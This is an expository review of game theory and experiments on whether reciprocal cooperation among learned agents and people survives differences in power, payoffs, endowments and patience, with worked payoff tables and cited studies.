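# Does cooperation between learned agents survive large differences in power?

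## What counts as cooperation, and what counts as power?

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training. It is either a reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error, or an agent built on a language model. When two such agents meet repeatedly and each can respond to the other's last move, they can come to help each other even though each pursues only its own reward. It is much less clear what happens to that cooperation when one side becomes far stronger or stops needing the other.

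Large differences in power could undermine cooperation or help sustain it. Between equals, the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation, and a party that retaliation can barely hurt has less reason to cooperate. But a strong party can also keep a group cooperating by punishing cheats. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, note that earlier verbal theories predicted both effects.

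Studies of equally powerful agents are only a starting point. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two learners come to cooperate when they value past experience and look far ahead. But even equals often fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents tended to settle on mutual defection. Most of the work also assumes that agents are equal. Colnaghi and colleagues make this point about research on reciprocity between pairs, and in *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) make a similar one about methods for training fair-minded agents.

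### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which all do better if all cooperate, yet each has a reason to defect. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on game theory at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. With the customary payoffs, A's first, one round looks like this:

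| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. A earns more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

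The dilemma remains when the players' payoffs are unequal, because its conditions only compare each player's payoffs with that player's other payoffs. Demir and colleagues give the example of a prisoner whose earlier conviction adds five years to every possible sentence. That prisoner is worse off in every outcome but has the same temptation to defect.

Repeating the game can change which strategy earns the most. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. (A discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round, plays the same role in the formulas.) Tit-for-tat is the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calculates what a partner can earn against it with the payoffs above. At w = 0.8, a partner that always cooperates earns 15 points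 over the whole encounter, one that always defects earns 9, and one that alternates between the two earns about 13.9. At w = 0.6, the alternating partner earns more than the steady cooperator, 7.8 points against 7.5, because tit-for-tat punishes each defection for only one round. Reciprocity therefore requires a high enough chance of meeting again, which at these payoffs means a w of at least 2/3.

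Tit-for-tat appeals to designers of agents because it is easy to explain and because, as *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) points out, a player who commits to it makes cooperation the partner's best choice. But when two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistaken defection can set off a long run of retaliation. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) therefore also discusses a generous version that retaliates only two times in three.

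The snowdrift game is milder. Two drivers find the road blocked, and clearing it is worth b to each. A driver who shovels alone loses c, and each loses c/2 if they share the work. With b = 6 and c = 4, two shovellers get 4 each, a lone shoveller gets 2 while the idle driver gets 6, and both get nothing if nobody shovels. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the conflict is mostly over who does the work.

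Two other games involve groups. In the public goods game, each player can keep an endowment or pay it into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players. If four players each start with 10 and the multiplier is 3, everyone ends with 30 if all contribute, but a player who keeps their 10 while the others contribute ends with 32.5.

In a shared-resource game, the players draw on a stock that regrows. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a pool of 120 dollars and four agents, each of whom may take up to 30 per round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of 120, but if less than 12 remains, the pool is gone for good. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave behind. Taking 3 dollars more therefore adds 1 to the taker's payoff and subtracts 0.75 from every agent's, including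 the taker's. If all four take 15, each earns 20 and the pool refills, but if all take 30, each earns 10 and the game ends.

### How a learned agent plays

A reinforcement learner begins without any knowledge of which moves are good. At each step it observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number. In Q-learning, a common method in this field, the agent keeps a Q-value for every pair of state and action: its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there and playing as well as it can afterwards. Each experience moves the estimate a little:

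new Q = old Q + η × (reward + δ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here η is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. Suppose the agent's Q-value for cooperating is 20. It cooperates, receives a reward of 3, and reaches a state where the highest Q-value is also 20. With δ = 0.9, the target for the update is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and with η = 0.1, the estimate rises from 20 to 20.1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it sometimes picks one at random because it might otherwise never learn that another action is better.

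*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that an agent whose state leaves out past moves can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat. Memory makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium.

Outside a payoff table, agents have no single action called "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines a sequential social dilemma, which plays out over many moves in a simulated world, and treats cooperation and defection as properties of a whole policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions). In the paper's Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid, and each can fire a beam that removes the other for a while after two hits. Firing earns no reward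 in itself, but removing the other agent leaves the apples to the one that fired. The paper classifies policies by how often they use the beam, then matches peaceful and aggressive policies against each other and enters their long-run rewards in a payoff table as R, T, S and P.

The world is a sequential social dilemma if those four numbers satisfy a set of inequalities. R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. There must also be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the snowdrift game has only greed. Demir and colleagues call the dilemma asymmetric when any of the four numbers differs between the agents.

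Such worlds have too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates the Q-values from the image on the screen. The learners in Leibo and colleagues' experiments are also independent, meaning that each treats the other as part of its environment and does not reason about how the other learns. As its partner learns, each learner therefore faces an environment whose rules seem to change slowly.

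A language-model agent usually enters a game with no training in it, so the experimenter describes the game in words. In Borah's set-up, a system prompt, the standing instruction at the head of the conversation, gives the agent its role, the rules of the pool, the payoff formula and the order of turns. Each round, a new message gives the size of the pool, the number of rounds left and a short history of play, and the model reasons in text before naming an amount. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever it learns about its partners during the game comes from that text. Unlike a Q-learner's behaviour, the model's can be swayed by wording, so Borah kept the prompts neutral. They gave agents power through the order of moves and the right to take, and did not describe the agents' personalities.

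### Kinds of power

Colnaghi and colleagues define power broadly, following social psychology, as asymmetric control over another's outcomes. Experiments give one party this control in several quite different ways.

One kind of power is the ability to give a larger benefit. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, each player can give up c to help the other. The strong player's help is worth (1 + α)b and the weak player's (1 − α)b, where the benefit asymmetry α runs from 0 for equals towards 1. If b = 4, c = 1 and α = 0.5, the strong player's help is worth 6 and the weak player's 2, so when both cooperate the weak player nets 5 and the strong player 1. Power in this sense is different from wealth, because the strong player has more influence over the other's payoff but gains less from cooperation.

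Power can also be the ability to punish. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a field where apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. In one version, only one agent has a "time-out beam", which removes any other agent it hits for 25 steps. That agent has no extra resources to give, but it can decide who gets to harvest.

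Other experiments vary the right to take or to move last. In Borah's game, three agents draw from the pool first, and the dominant agent sees what they took before it draws. As a "boss", it may take up to 30 dollars, the same limit as the others. As a "king", it may take everything left. The others can respond only in the next round, if the pool lasts that long.

A party can also be strong because it does not need the deal. Its outside option is what it gets if it stops dealing with the other party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional prisoner's dilemma with a third move, staying out, whose payoff lies between P and R. A baboon, for example, may groom itself instead of trading grooming with a partner. A party's stake is the difference between what it gains from cooperation and its outside option. With R = 3, a player who can earn 2.9 alone has a stake of 0.1 per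 round, while a partner who can earn only 1.1 has a stake of 1.9. The chance of meeting again matters in the same way, since a player who expects no further dealings loses nothing later by cheating now.

Skill is the hardest kind of power to quantify. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) discusses "learning-aware" agents, which account for how their own play will affect a partner's learning. Such an agent could reward a simple Q-learner's cooperation for a while to raise the Q-value the learner puts on cooperating. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It can lead a partner into mutual cooperation or into extortion, where cooperating is still the partner's best reply but the extortioner gets most of the gain.

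A player can have one of these advantages without the others. The player with the most to give may be unable to punish, and a king with full control of the pool may reason badly about how it regrows. A finding about one kind of power is therefore weak evidence about another, particularly when the strong party gains little from cooperation in one experiment and much in the other.

### Three outcomes

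When power becomes unequal, cooperation can end, continue on worse terms for the weak, or continue largely unharmed. Many experiments report the joint payoff, the sum of what everyone earned, and that figure cannot tell the three apart. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs above are enough to show it. Full cooperation pays 3 to each player, 6 in all. Now compare three cases, in average points per round:

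| What happens | Strong | Weak | Joint | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in 11 rounds of 12 and both defect in the other | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.67 | 1.00 |
| The weak always cooperates; the strong defects every third round | 3.67 | 2.00 | 5.67 | 0.85 |
| The strong leaves for an outside option worth 4.67; the weak is left with 1 | 4.67 | 1.00 | 5.67 | 0.68 |

The last column uses the equality measure of Perolat and colleagues, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For two players, it equals 1 − |difference| / (2 × sum). Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track a group with mixed motives, so they also report efficiency (the total reward), sustainability (how late in the game rewards still arrive) and peace (how rarely agents are in time-out). Borah likewise measures total payoff, payoff equality and the survival of the pool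 separately.

The equality measure can also mislead. In the example with α = 0.5, two faithful cooperators earn 1 and 5, and the measure falls to 0.67 although neither has defected. Demir and colleagues argue for rescaling each agent's reward from its own worst possible result to its best before comparing agents. By the same reasoning, "worse terms" has to mean worse than the weak party would get under full cooperation in the same game, and its outside option limits how far the terms can worsen before it has no reason to stay. In the second row of the table, the weak player still earns twice what it would under mutual defection. If the strong player defected in two of every three rounds, the weak player would earn only 1, the same as under mutual defection, but the joint payoff would still be 5.33, eight-ninths of its maximum.

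## Why does reciprocity fail when one side has little to gain?

When two players are unequal, one can lose much more from retaliation than the other. Each player therefore has its own condition for cooperating, and cooperation lasts only if both conditions hold.

### The condition for each player

Take the harshest form of the threat, permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. Both players cooperate until someone defects, and from then on both defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

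δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where T, R and P are that player's own payoffs. The discount factor is the player's own too. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, notes that when patience differs, permanent retaliation is an equilibrium if and only if each player's discount factor exceeds a threshold.

The numerator, T − R, is the gain from cheating once. The denominator is that gain plus the player's stake, R − P. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the gain and the stake are both 2, so the required δ is 2/4 = 0.50, compared with 2/3 for tit-for-tat.

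Now suppose that one player acquires a better outside option. If the partner retaliates by ending the cooperation, this player falls back on the outside option, which takes the place of P in the formula:

| Outside option | Stake per round | Required δ | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 | 0 | none below 1 | – |

The last column gives the average number of rounds in an encounter if δ is the chance of meeting again. An outside option of 2.9 is still worse than cooperation, but the player will forgo a one-time gain of 2 only if the encounter is expected to last at least 21 rounds. At 3, the player loses nothing when cooperation ends, so no δ below 1 is enough to sustain it.

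The partner's outside option is still 1, so it needs a δ of only 0.50 to cooperate in every row. But cooperation lasts only if δ reaches the higher of the two players' thresholds. If δ is 0.8 and one player can earn 2.9 alone, that player defects, and the partner, foreseeing this, defects as well. When both players are equally tempted to cheat, the one with less to gain from cooperation has the higher threshold.

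Changing the strategy would not sustain full cooperation in the last row. Vogt and Weesie (2004), in *Social Support among Heterogeneous Partners*, point out that permanent retaliation is the most severe punishment available in this kind of game, so if it cannot sustain full cooperation, no milder strategy can. This assumes that the partner can only withdraw its help. If the partner could also do damage, the strong player would have more to lose. The payoffs would also be different if the strong player cared about the partner.

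Vogt and Weesie study two colleagues who sometimes need each other's help, and argue that mutual help depends on the one with less to gain. Suppose that exactly one of them needs help in each round and that the benefit of receiving help is three times the burden of giving it. If each needs help half the time, mutual help is stable when the chance of another round is at least 0.5. If one needs help a third of the time and the other two thirds, the threshold rises to 0.75, because the colleague who needs less help gives it twice as often as they receive it. The colleague who needs more help would keep helping at about 0.37.

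They also show that one inequality can offset another. Suppose that A gains four times as much from receiving help as it loses by giving it, while B gains only twice as much. If both need help equally often, the threshold is 0.67. If B is the one in need two thirds of the time, the threshold falls to 0.6, because B gets help more often. If A is in need two thirds of the time, it rises to 1, and no relationship lasts long enough. A party can therefore be much stronger in one respect and still gain enough to cooperate.

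### When the strong side's help is worth more

In the model of Colnaghi and colleagues, the strong player's T is (1 − α)b, its R is (1 − α)b − c and its P is 0. Putting these into the formula gives their result for tit-for-tat, which is stable only if

w > c/((1 − α)b)

The weak player, who receives (1 + α)b, has a threshold of c/((1 + α)b), which falls as α rises. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the numbers are:

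| α | Strong nets | Weak nets | Joint | w the strong needs | w the weak needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | impossible | 0.24 |

Cooperation becomes impossible at α = 0.6, well before the weak player's help is worthless. Above that point, the strong player loses from every round of mutual cooperation, so it prefers mutual defection and the game is no longer strictly a social dilemma.

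Passing the threshold only means that cooperation can last once it is common. Colnaghi and colleagues model two large groups, one strong and one weak, in which more successful strategies spread. They find that universal defection is stable at every α and w. Their equations also show that cooperation is harder to start when power is unequal. At w = 0.9, with equal power, reciprocating does better than defecting once about 7% of potential partners reciprocate. At α = 0.5, a strong player does better by reciprocating only if about 44% of the weak reciprocate, while a weak player needs only 4% of the strong to do so.

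Colnaghi and colleagues then let power change from one encounter to the next, so that everyone is sometimes strong and sometimes weak. A strategy now specifies whether to play tit-for-tat or always defect with each type of partner (equal, stronger or weaker), which gives eight possible strategies. These compete in a finite population, where a strategy can also become dominant by chance. In the prisoner's dilemma with 500 players and α = 0.5, defecting against everyone prevails when w is low, and reciprocating with everyone prevails when w is high. Strategies that take power into account almost never win. The one partial exception, which reciprocates only with equals, does best in a narrow range of w and only in large populations. As α rises, the average rate of cooperation falls, and it falls further when w is high.

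In the snowdrift game, by contrast, the favoured strategy at low to intermediate values of w reciprocates with equals and stronger partners but defects against weaker ones. When two unequal players both use this strategy, the weak one starts by clearing the road alone. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the weak player loses 0.8 by doing all the work and nets 0.7, while the strong player nets 0.5 for doing nothing. If both had worked, the weak player would have netted 1.1 and the strong player 0.1. The joint payoff is 1.2 either way, so the difference in power changes who does the work without reducing the total.

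Colnaghi and colleagues explain that the weak accept this because they will get the same treatment when they are strong. A permanently weak party cannot count on that. But even with no future reward, it does better by clearing the road alone, for a payoff of 0.7, than by leaving it blocked, for a payoff of 0. Vogt and Weesie describe a similar pattern in dilemmas where one volunteer is enough. The outcome depends on the person who gains most relative to what they give up by volunteering, and inequality can make cooperation more likely. So whether a power gap destroys cooperation depends partly on whether the task needs both parties.

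### A failure of division

In the table above, the joint payoff from mutual cooperation is 1.2 at every α, because Colnaghi and colleagues built the model so that power changes who gets the benefits but not their total. At α = 0.7, cooperation fails because the weak player receives 1.3 and the strong player −0.1, and the players have no way to divide the total differently.

Suppose the weak player could pay the strong one 0.4 in every round as part of cooperating, so that withholding the payment counts as defection. The strong player now gives up 0.4 to receive 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and needs a w of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The weak player gives up 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to receive 1.7, and needs a w of 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. Cooperation was impossible at any w without the payment, but is now stable when w is above about 0.57. In each round of cooperation, the strong player nets 0.3 and the weak player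 nets 0.9.

The weak player has to keep paying the strong player. If it paid a large sum once at the start, the strong player could keep the money and would then face the same payoffs as before and still have the same reason to defect.

Cooperation is most stable with a payment of about 0.48. Both players then need the same w, about 0.52, which is the lowest common threshold. An equal split is less stable. It would take a payment of 0.7 and leave each player with 0.6, but the weak player would be giving up 1.1 to receive 1.7 and would need a w of 0.65. Vogt and Weesie's result on offsetting inequalities would lead one to expect this, since the best adjustment makes the two thresholds equal but need not make the payoffs equal.

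A payment can also make cooperation possible in the earlier case of a player with an outside option of 3. If the partner pays 1 per round, the strong player gets 4 from cooperation and needs a δ of 0.67, while the partner keeps 2 and needs 0.75. No payment would work if the outside option were above 5. Cooperation produces 6 in all and the partner can get 1 without it, so the partner could leave the strong player with at most 5.

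Payment also fails when the weak player has nothing the strong player wants. As α approaches 1, the weak player's help becomes worthless to the strong player, so the weak player must offer something else, such as money, goods or access. The weak player's gain may also be something it cannot transfer, such as better health or protection from attack. In that case, nobody can transfer any of the joint payoff of 1.2 to the strong player.

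### Which divisions can last

When α = 0.7 and w = 0.8, any payment from 0.2 to 0.96 per round satisfies both players' conditions for stable reciprocity, so those conditions don't determine how the players split the gains. At the lowest payment, the strong player nets 0.1 and the weak player nets 1.1. At the highest, the strong player nets 0.86 and the weak player nets 0.34.

This is an instance of a general result, the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, define a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. According to the theorem, any set of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than its reservation value is the outcome of some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the players are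 patient enough.

In the proof, the players follow whatever sequence of moves produces the chosen payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to its reservation value forever. For a patient player, a single gain cannot make up for a permanent loss. But the others may not want to carry out a punishment that hurts them too. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the result still holds for two players, using punishments that last a limited number of rounds and punishing any player who fails to carry them out. Reluctance to punish is not a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium.

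Players also do not need unlimited computing power to find such an arrangement. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, give an efficient method of finding approximate equilibria for players with limited computing power and memory, assuming that secure public-key encryption exists. But the method calculates the equilibrium from the payoffs, so it does not show that agents learning by trial and error would reach one.

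The theorem permits very unequal divisions because it requires only that each player do better than its reservation value. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, that value is 1. Suppose the weak player always cooperates while the strong player defects in just under two thirds of the rounds. The strong player then averages nearly 4.33 per round and the weak player barely more than 1. If both are patient enough, this arrangement can last, as can an equal split of 3 each. The weak player accepts it because the strong player would respond to any refusal by defecting permanently, which would leave the weak player with 1 per round.

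When the strong player takes more, the weak player has the smaller stake in cooperation and needs more patience to sustain it. If the strong player defects in every third round, the weak player is most tempted to cheat in the round just before. Cooperating then brings 3 now and 0 in the next round, while cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every round after that. The weak player keeps cooperating only if its discount factor δ is at least about 0.74, compared with 0.50 under equal terms.

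Power enters the theorem through the reservation values. If the strong party can seize what the weak party owns, or hurt it with little loss to itself, the weak party's reservation value falls and even worse terms for it become sustainable. A better outside option raises the strong party's reservation value and rules out the terms least favourable to it. In both cases the range of possible divisions shifts towards the strong party but usually remains wide. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, observe that the standard theory typically cannot rule out any combination of actions and in that sense predicts little about behaviour. Predicting which division two unequal players will reach requires looking at how they bargain or learn.

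### Unequal patience

Players can differ in how much they care about the future as well as in their payoffs. Vogt and Weesie calculate each player's discount factor, the δ in the condition, by multiplying the chance of meeting again, which both players share, by that player's own patience. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9 and a player values the next round half as much as the present one, its δ is 0.45. With the usual payoffs, that player will defect however patient its partner is.

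A strong position can itself make a player more patient. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, relay an argument from Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) that parties in different financial positions may face different interest rates, and so weigh present and future money differently even if they can borrow. In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner also found that when players differ in patience, both can do better than under any fixed division if the impatient player takes more of the gain early and the patient one takes more of it later.

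Suppose that one player has a δ of 0.8 and the other 0.95. A player "takes" a round by defecting while the other cooperates, which pays 5 and 0. The table gives average payoffs per round, weighted by each player's own discount factor:

| Plan | Impatient player | Patient player |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The impatient takes the first two rounds; after that, both cooperate but the patient takes every third round | 3.22 | 3.28 |
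| The impatient takes the first five rounds; the patient takes all the rest | 3.36 | 3.87 |

Two equally patient players could never average more than 6 between them in this game, but both trades exceed that. The first trade is stable under permanent retaliation because each player always gains more by continuing than by defecting. The second would be better for both players if both kept to it, but it fails because the impatient player would get 0 forever from the sixth round on, when it could get at least 1 by defecting. The patient player can foresee this, so it has no reason to give up the first five rounds.

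Making the players more patient would not make the second plan work, since 0 forever is worse than 1 forever at any discount factor. Lehrer and Pauzner prove more generally that, for two players, some trades would leave both better off than they could be alone, yet no equilibrium sustains them, however patient the players are. A trade over time lasts only if the player who has already received their share still has something to lose. For any number of players, Dasgupta and Ghosh construct equilibria that meet this requirement. The players trade during an opening phase of limited length, then settle permanently into a division that equally patient players could also sustain.

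When players differ in patience, payments between them do not always restore full cooperation. *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Fong and Surti, 2009) analyzes the best equilibria when the players can pay each other. If their discount factors are far enough apart, these equilibria involve only partial cooperation, even in games where full cooperation would produce the largest total payoff. The less patient player repeatedly pays the more patient one. If both are patient enough, they cooperate fully, and the less patient player still makes the payments.

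All of this assumes that each player knows how patient the other is. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, drop that assumption and derive conditions under which full cooperation can still arise. When players are uncertain about each other's patience, even a patient player has reason to defect if it thinks its partner is probably about to defect.

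In the extreme case, one player does not care about the future at all. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses a long-lived player who faces a succession of opponents, each of whom plays only once. If both sides move at the same time, every opponent cheats, so the long-lived player also cheats in every round, however patient it is.

The order of moves can change this. If the short-lived player moves first, the long-lived player can punish cheating within the same round. With the usual payoffs, the short-lived player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for cheating, so it cooperates even if it doesn't care about the future. The long-lived player could still cheat in reply, but it would lose the cooperation of later opponents, so it cooperates if its δ is at least 0.50. If the short-lived player moves second, its opponent can't punish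 cheating in time, and cooperation fails again. A strong party that is indifferent to the future could therefore be a reliable partner if it had to move first and the weak could respond at once in a way that reduced its payoff.

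## What happens when people of unequal power face the same dilemma?

The conditions for stable reciprocity assume players who care only about their own payoffs. People also compare their earnings with their partner's, and some reject an arrangement that pays them well because it pays their partner more. Inequality could therefore damage cooperation among people more than the theory predicts, or less, since people often cooperate where purely selfish players would not.

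### Unequal payoffs

*Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007) reports an experiment in which 54 students in Bonn played a prisoner's dilemma for 40 rounds with the same partner. Nine pairs played each of three versions. In the high-payoff version, each player received 12 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection, 18 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating alone. In the low-payoff version, both received two thirds of those amounts. In the unequal version, one player had the high payoffs and the other the low ones, and both knew it.

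| Version | Cooperative choices | Rounds in which both cooperated | Pairs that both cooperated for more than 20 rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 70% | 65% | 7 of 9 |
| Both high | 59% | 48% | 4 of 9 |
| Unequal | 39% | 22% | 1 of 9 |

Selfish incentives do not explain the drop. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by two thirds leaves the δ required for permanent retaliation at 0.50, so each member of an unequal pair had as much reason to cooperate as a member of an equal pair. (The students knew that round 40 was the last, so perfectly selfish and far-sighted players would have defected throughout in all three versions.)

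Low earners broke off cooperation more often than high earners. After rounds in which both players cooperated, low earners defected nine times and high earners twice. After rounds in which both defected, high earners tried cooperating 28 times and low earners 11 times. However, the low earners' nine defections came from only four pairs, so they are weak evidence about who defects first.

Beckenkamp and colleagues think the two players disagreed about what was fair. Steady cooperation paid the high earner 12 and the low earner 8 per round. If the low earner had defected every fourth round while the high earner always cooperated, both would have averaged 9. The low earner could see an occasional defection as a fair correction, while the high earner, who had not chosen the payoffs, could see it as cheating. No pair managed the equalising pattern. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20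 rounds and averaged 9 and 6, so both earned less than they would have by cooperating.

Some of the older experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review also suggest that unequal payoffs reduce cooperation. Sheposh and Gallo (1973) had 80 people play 50 rounds and found 31% cooperation when one player's payoffs were three times the other's, compared with 39% between equals. In the unequal games, the low earners cooperated 25% of the time and the high earners 37%. Talley (1974) varied what players knew about each other's payoffs. Full information increased cooperation in equal games and reduced it in unequal ones, as one would expect if comparing payoffs made unequal players less cooperative. But Schellenberg (1964) found no significant difference between equal and unequal games when participants played each other.

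None of these experiments separates a dislike of unequal earnings from a weak incentive to cooperate as cleanly as the one that Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) report in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*. They recruited 770 students, 110 for each treatment. Each student played ten matches, and after every round the roll of a die decided whether the match went on. Defecting on a cooperator always paid 10, mutual defection 3 and cooperating alone 0. Only the reward for mutual cooperation differed. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a match:

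| Mutual cooperation pays | δ needed | Cooperation at δ = 0.1 | Cooperation at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0.14 | 40% | 70% |
| 6 and 6 | 0.57 | 11% | 34% |
| 9 and 6 | 0.57 | 12% | 32% |
| 9 and 6, with the players swapping roles every round | 0.44 | – | 50% |

Pairs who stood to earn 9 and 6 cooperated as often as pairs who stood to earn 6 each. A small gain for one player was enough to lower cooperation, and the unequal division did not lower it further. The players who would have received 9 needed a δ of only 0.14 to cooperate. Yet Bland and colleagues estimate that at δ = 0.8, only 28% of them used a strategy that begins with cooperation, compared with 32% of the players who would have received 6. This fits the earlier argument that a player who expects its partner to defect will defect too.

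Bland and colleagues also measured each student's envy, meaning dislike of earning less than someone else, in a separate bargaining game. Envy was unrelated to whether the student cooperated. Students who felt more guilt, meaning dislike of earning more than someone else, cooperated more, whether or not the payoffs were equal.

The study by Bland and colleagues is far larger than the Bonn study, so it deserves more weight on whether inequality alone deters people from cooperating. The two results may still be compatible. At δ = 0.8, a match in the larger study lasts five rounds on average, which leaves little time to dispute the terms, while the Bonn pairs had 40 rounds in which a low earner could try to even out earnings. Inequality may have little effect on whether people start cooperating but make long relationships less stable, though neither experiment tests this directly.

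### Unequal endowments and productivity

People can also differ in how much they can give and in how much good their giving does. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies both differences in a repeated public goods game. Players receive a new endowment each round, and their contributions are multiplied by their own productivity and then shared equally. With two players, productivity lies between 1 and 2, so a contributed token brings the pair more than one token but returns less than one to the contributor.

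Full cooperation can last only if each player's δ satisfies

δ ≥ (2 − own productivity) × own endowment / (partner's productivity × partner's endowment)

This applies the previous section's condition to the new game. The numerator is twice what a player saves by contributing nothing for a round, and the denominator is twice what the partner's contribution is worth to that player. A player with a large endowment is harder to discipline because they have more to withhold and their partner has less to withhold in return.

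Suppose A has a productivity of 1.9, B has a productivity of 1.3, and they receive 100 tokens in total each round. If each gets 50, A needs a δ of at least 0.1 × 50 / (1.3 × 50), or 0.08, and B needs at least 0.7 × 50 / (1.9 × 50), or 0.37. If A gets 75 and B gets 25, A needs 0.23 and B needs 0.12, so the δ required for cooperation falls from 0.37 to 0.23. If B gets the 75 instead, B would need a δ of 1.11, which is impossible. Full cooperation would then give each player 72.5, less than the 75 B starts with.

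The most stable division gives A about 69 tokens and B about 31, and both then need a δ of 0.17. As with the payments between unequal partners discussed earlier, the best adjustment makes the two thresholds equal. Greater inequality makes cooperation harder, and once A holds 93 tokens or more, B's contribution is worth too little to keep A cooperating at any δ. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a limit, so cooperation is never possible when one player holds nearly everything.

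They then tested five combinations online. They recruited 436 people, and 203 pairs completed the game, which lasted at least 20 rounds and then continued with a 50% chance after each round. The last two columns of the table give the share of their endowments that the pairs contributed and the surplus, which is how far their total earnings exceeded their endowments:

| Version | Endowments (A, B) | Productivity (A, B) | δ needed | Contributed | Surplus |
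|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned: the more productive has more | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned: the more productive has less | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

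Contributions were high in the three versions with a low threshold and much lower in the other two. Unequal productivity did not reduce contributions, and neither did a threefold difference in endowments when the more productive player had the larger endowment. These aligned pairs also earned the largest surplus, because most of what they contributed was multiplied by 1.9.

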